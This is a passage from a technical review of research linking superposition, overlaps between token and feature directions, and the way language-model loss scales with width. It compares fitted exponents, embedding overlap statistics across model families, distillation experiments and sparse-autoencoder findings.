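Liu and colleagues examined four families of openly available models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). No token's row had zero length in any of them, so every token has a direction. Because n is much larger than m, these directions must overlap. In four collections of text, token frequency fell roughly as 1/rank. At that rate of decline, the toy model's loss falls as 1/m if it represents all features.

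Liu and colleagues scaled the rows to unit length and averaged the squared overlaps over all pairs. The averages fell roughly as 1/m from narrow models to wide ones, but the points were so scattered that they did not fit a line to them.

They also measured each model's loss on the four text collections and fitted

$$L = C\,m^{-\gamma} + L_{\text{rest}},$$

with the same C and γ for all models and a separate constant $L_{\text{rest}}$ for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. The constant is necessary because text is partly unpredictable, however wide the model. The fitted exponent γ was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size and data, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 by multiplying two exponents. The loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, and the number of parameters grows as $m^{2.52}$.

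### From overlaps to cross-entropy

Language models minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the actual next token. Liu and colleagues connect it to overlaps through an idealised case in which the final hidden vector has length 1 and points exactly along the row of the correct token i. If every row has length s and $u_{ij}$ is the overlap of rows i and j, the correct token scores s and token j scores $s\,u_{ij}$. The loss is then

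$$\ln\Big[1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-s(1-u_{ij})}\Big].$$

When the scores $s\,u_{ij}$ are small, each term is approximately $e^{-s}(1 + s\,u_{ij} + s^2u_{ij}^2/2)$. If the whole sum is also small, the logarithm is close to the sum itself, and the part that depends on the width is

$$\frac{s^2e^{-s}}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}u_{ij}^2 \approx \frac{n\,s^2e^{-s}}{2m}.$$

This argument assumes that the earlier layers make no mistakes and that s does not change with the width. Nothing in the formula keeps s fixed, since longer rows would make the loss arbitrarily small. Liu and colleagues argue that very long rows would prevent the model from spreading probability among the several plausible continuations that a sentence usually has. In the four families, the average row length varied little with width. Liu and colleagues also assume that the linear terms add up to a constant that depends on the data but not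 on the width. This constant should be slightly positive, because tokens that can replace each other, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", acquire similar directions.

The idealised case also implies a size for the effect, which turns out to be too small. Without the assumption that the sum is small, the coefficient of 1/m for random overlaps is

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n e^{-s}}{1+n e^{-s}}.$$

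With 50,000 tokens, this is at most 36 for any s. Fits that separate width from depth in real models give coefficients of about 380 and 540. At least in this simple form, overlap between token rows would therefore account for less than a tenth of the width-dependent loss. The rest must come from something the idealised case omits, perhaps the difficulty of expressing many plausible continuations at once, or crosstalk between features inside the model.

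### What a slope of 1/m can decide

Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and the lowest possible value is the Welch bound. For 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.92 times the random value, a difference far too small to see in such scattered data. A slope of 1/m therefore cannot show that training arranges the rows better than chance.

The shape of the distribution is more informative, because random directions would give overlaps close to a normal curve, whereas the overlaps in an equiangular tight frame take only two values. Luisto plotted the overlaps between input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter a model, for a range of older models. After centring and rescaling, the distributions looked much like a normal curve.

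The centring hides a large departure from the random model, however. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, so Luisto's figures for it also describe the output rows:

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Width (m) | 768 | 1,024 |
| Mean overlap | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.076 | 0.098 |
| Mean squared overlap × m | 58 | 100 |
| Variance of overlaps × m | 2.2 | 2.3 |

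Random directions would give 1 in both of the last two rows. The mean squared overlap is far higher than the random value and rises with width instead of falling. The variance falls roughly as 1/m and is a little over twice the random value, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

A positive average overlap doesn't necessarily cause errors. If all rows have a component in common, it adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between scores. The mean squared overlap includes this harmless part, so the variance of the overlaps is a better measure of crosstalk at the output.

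Even a perfect match there would test only part of the theory. In the idealised case, a single token is correct and each wrong token receives crosstalk from only one overlap, so the case doesn't test the Gaussian models' description of the sum of many small contributions. Internal features would produce such sums, but there are probably far more of them than tokens, and their directions are unknown.

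### Newer model families

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the overlaps between input embeddings in dozens of more recent models and reported the mean plus two standard deviations for each model. For random directions, this figure would be $2/\sqrt m$. The mean squared overlap must be at least a fifth of the square of the reported figure, and the last column of the table gives this lower limit as a multiple of $1/m$.

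| Model | Width | Mean + 2 SD | Random directions | Mean squared overlap × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 4,096 | 0.049 | 0.031 | at least 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | at least 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | at least 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | at least 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | at least 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.068 | 0.024 | at least 6.6 |
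| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.044 | at least 18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 | at least 30 |

All of these models have larger overlaps than random directions would. Their overlaps also shrink less with width than the random model predicts. Between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, the random value halves but the measured one drops by only 13%. Part of the excess is a small positive shift of the whole distribution, and part is a long tail of related tokens, including spelling variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

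Guha divides the models into two groups, one below 0.1 and one above 0.2. Most of the second group are small models that use the same matrix for input and output. *Probability Signature* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-3B is one of these, so its large overlaps are also present in the output rows that Liu and colleagues analysed. In models with separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors are nearly perpendicular, and we can learn little about the output rows from the input embeddings.

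Guha concludes that training packs embeddings much more tightly than chance, because a formula fitted to random vectors allows only about 277 directions at Llama 2 7B's tolerance of 0.0645, whereas the model has 32,000 tokens. But the formula limits the largest overlap in a set, and 0.0645 is the model's mean overlap plus two standard deviations, which some pairs of tokens exceed. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.031, about half the model's figure, however many directions there are.

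In another experiment, Guha used gradient descent to push up to 32,000 vectors apart. This reduced the largest overlap to about $\sqrt{1.29\,\ln(n/m)/m}$, which has nearly the same form as Jain's theoretical bound for careful placement. At the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, the formula gives a largest overlap of 0.025. The model's embeddings are therefore far from the tightest packing, and on average they are further from perpendicular than random vectors.

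### Separating width from depth

Wider language models usually have more layers too, so the exponent of 0.91 describes the combined effect of both. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate them with the formula

$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-1} + B\,\ell^{-1} + K\,D^{-1/3},$$

where ℓ is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and $L_0$, A, B and K are fitted constants. They attribute the width term to superposition and the depth term to many similar layers averaging out one another's errors.

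The best test of the formula uses 235 Chinchilla training runs. A fit with free exponents gave 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. The width effect remains when separated from the depth effect, although 0.87 and the earlier 0.91 are both slightly more than two standard errors below 1. A finite vocabulary cannot explain the shortfall, because the Welch bound falls a little faster than 1/m.

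The formula helps explain the earlier Chinchilla estimate. If the parameter count grows as $m^{2.52}$, depth grows roughly as $m^{0.52}$. In models of the best shape, the width term is twice the depth term, so their sum falls roughly as $m^{-0.84}$, consistent with the inferred exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Two other model families fit the formula, but neither can be used to test the width exponent. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents and fitted three constants to six models. In the Farseer family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects.

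An exponent near 1 also has more than one possible cause. Liu and colleagues mention two theories that don't involve overlapping directions. In one, many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, so averaging gives 1/m. In the other, 1/m results from limited training data.

The main rival explanation is that narrow models drop rare features. If feature frequency falls as $1/\text{rank}^a$, the loss falls with width $m$ as $m^{-(a-1)}$. If features were distributed like tokens, $a$ would be close to 1 and the loss would barely depend on width, contrary to observation. But the internal features could have a different distribution, and $a = 1.9$ would reproduce the measured exponent. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the matching exponents as a reason for further tests and do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

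### Narrow copies of one model

A cleaner experiment would vary only the width. Sarkar and Deka (2026) did this in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* by training five "student" models to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher", a method called distillation. The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. The teacher and all five students had 24 layers.

| Student width | 128 | 256 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
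|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss (nats per token) | 1.320 | 1.008 | 0.733 | 0.652 | 0.586 |

The fitted curve, $11.6\,m^{-0.47} + 0.13$, declines much more slowly than 1/m. A constant plus a multiple of 1/m, chosen to pass through the first and last points, would give 0.90 at width 256, well below the measured 1.008.

Sarkar and Deka attribute this loss to dropped features rather than crosstalk. In their theory, a student of width $m$ keeps the $m/(p\ln(1/p))$ most important features, and its loss is the total importance of the rest. Keeping all $n$ features therefore requires a width of $pn\ln(1/p)$, the same expression as the critical width of Guo and colleagues. A sparse autoencoder found about 28,700 features in a middle layer of the teacher, with 218 active on average, which gives a critical width of 1,065. The number of features is uncertain because the autoencoder could represent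 at most 32,768.

The theory assigns no loss to crosstalk between the features that a student keeps. In the toy model, however, these features account for all of the loss once the layer reaches the critical width. To match the measurements, Sarkar and Deka multiply the predicted loss by 9 and add a constant of about 0.6. The adjusted prediction explains 99% of the variance, but this is a weak test because the fit has two adjustable numbers and uses five points that decline smoothly.

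They interpret the constant as a limit set by the architecture, but incomplete training is a more likely cause. The widest student has the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly and reach zero loss. The students saw about 490 million tokens, while the teacher saw about 300 billion. If the gap between a student's loss and its best possible loss varies with width, the fitted exponent of 0.47 may not measure a limit on representation.

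### Interference that carries meaning

Sparse autoencoders also allow a more direct look at overlaps inside a model. In *Signal in the Noise* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues took the directions that these autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small and computed the overlap of every pair within a layer.

Most overlaps are small. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% were below 0.1, compared with almost 99% expected for random directions at that model's width of 512. The difference is greater among the largest overlaps. The largest overlap among 32,768 random directions would be about 0.26, but Gong and colleagues collected 459,229 pairs of features with overlaps above 0.4, counting only pairs that had dissimilar descriptions and similar counterparts in both models.

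To find out whether these pairs were meaningful, they asked two language models to look for less obvious associations, such as a shared situation or a causal link. At least one of the two found a plausible association in 27.7% of the pairs. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a language model can find a connection between almost any two things. In a second test, they gave GPT-5-mini 3,800 high-overlap pairs, each alongside a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, and asked which pair was more closely related. It picked the high-overlap pair 64.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so overlap carries some information about meaning, but not much.

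The overlaps also affected the models' output. When Gong and colleagues added one feature's direction to the hidden vector, tokens associated with an apparently unrelated feature became more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap between the two features. This held after they controlled for how similar the features' descriptions were, although the effects were much weaker in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M.

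Evidence that the same patterns exist in larger models is mixed. Gong and colleagues placed text that activates an interfering feature before a prompt and checked whether tokens of the target type entered the 30 most likely predictions. For locations in Llama-3.1-70B, this happened 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random text. For scientific terms in Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 20.4% and 20.2%. Several other feature types also showed no clear transfer.

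On their conference slide, Gong and colleagues write that superposition in large language models is "NOT random". The large overlaps they found rule out random placement of the autoencoder's directions. They may not rule it out for the model's own features, because the autoencoder may not recover those features accurately. For example, an autoencoder can split one feature into several similar directions, which creates large overlaps that the model may not have. Restricting the analysis to directions with dissimilar descriptions reduces this problem but relies on the descriptions being accurate.

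None of this conflicts with an average overlap of about the random size, because large overlaps can be too rare to affect the average much. A set of 32,768 directions has 537 million pairs. If half a million pairs in a single layer had an overlap of 0.4, they would raise the mean squared overlap by less than 8% above its value for random directions in 512 dimensions.

Features can even be arranged with structure without changing the distribution of overlaps. If related features are assigned the random directions that happen to overlap most, the histogram of overlaps and the spectrum of the Gram matrix are the same as under a random assignment, but related features now interfere with each other most. If related features also tend to be active together, as in the toy models trained on real text, the crosstalk on a given input can be much larger or smaller than the random model predicts, and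 it can help the readout as well as harm it. Detecting this structure requires knowing which features overlap and how often they occur together, which can't be determined from the mean squared overlap or its decline with width.
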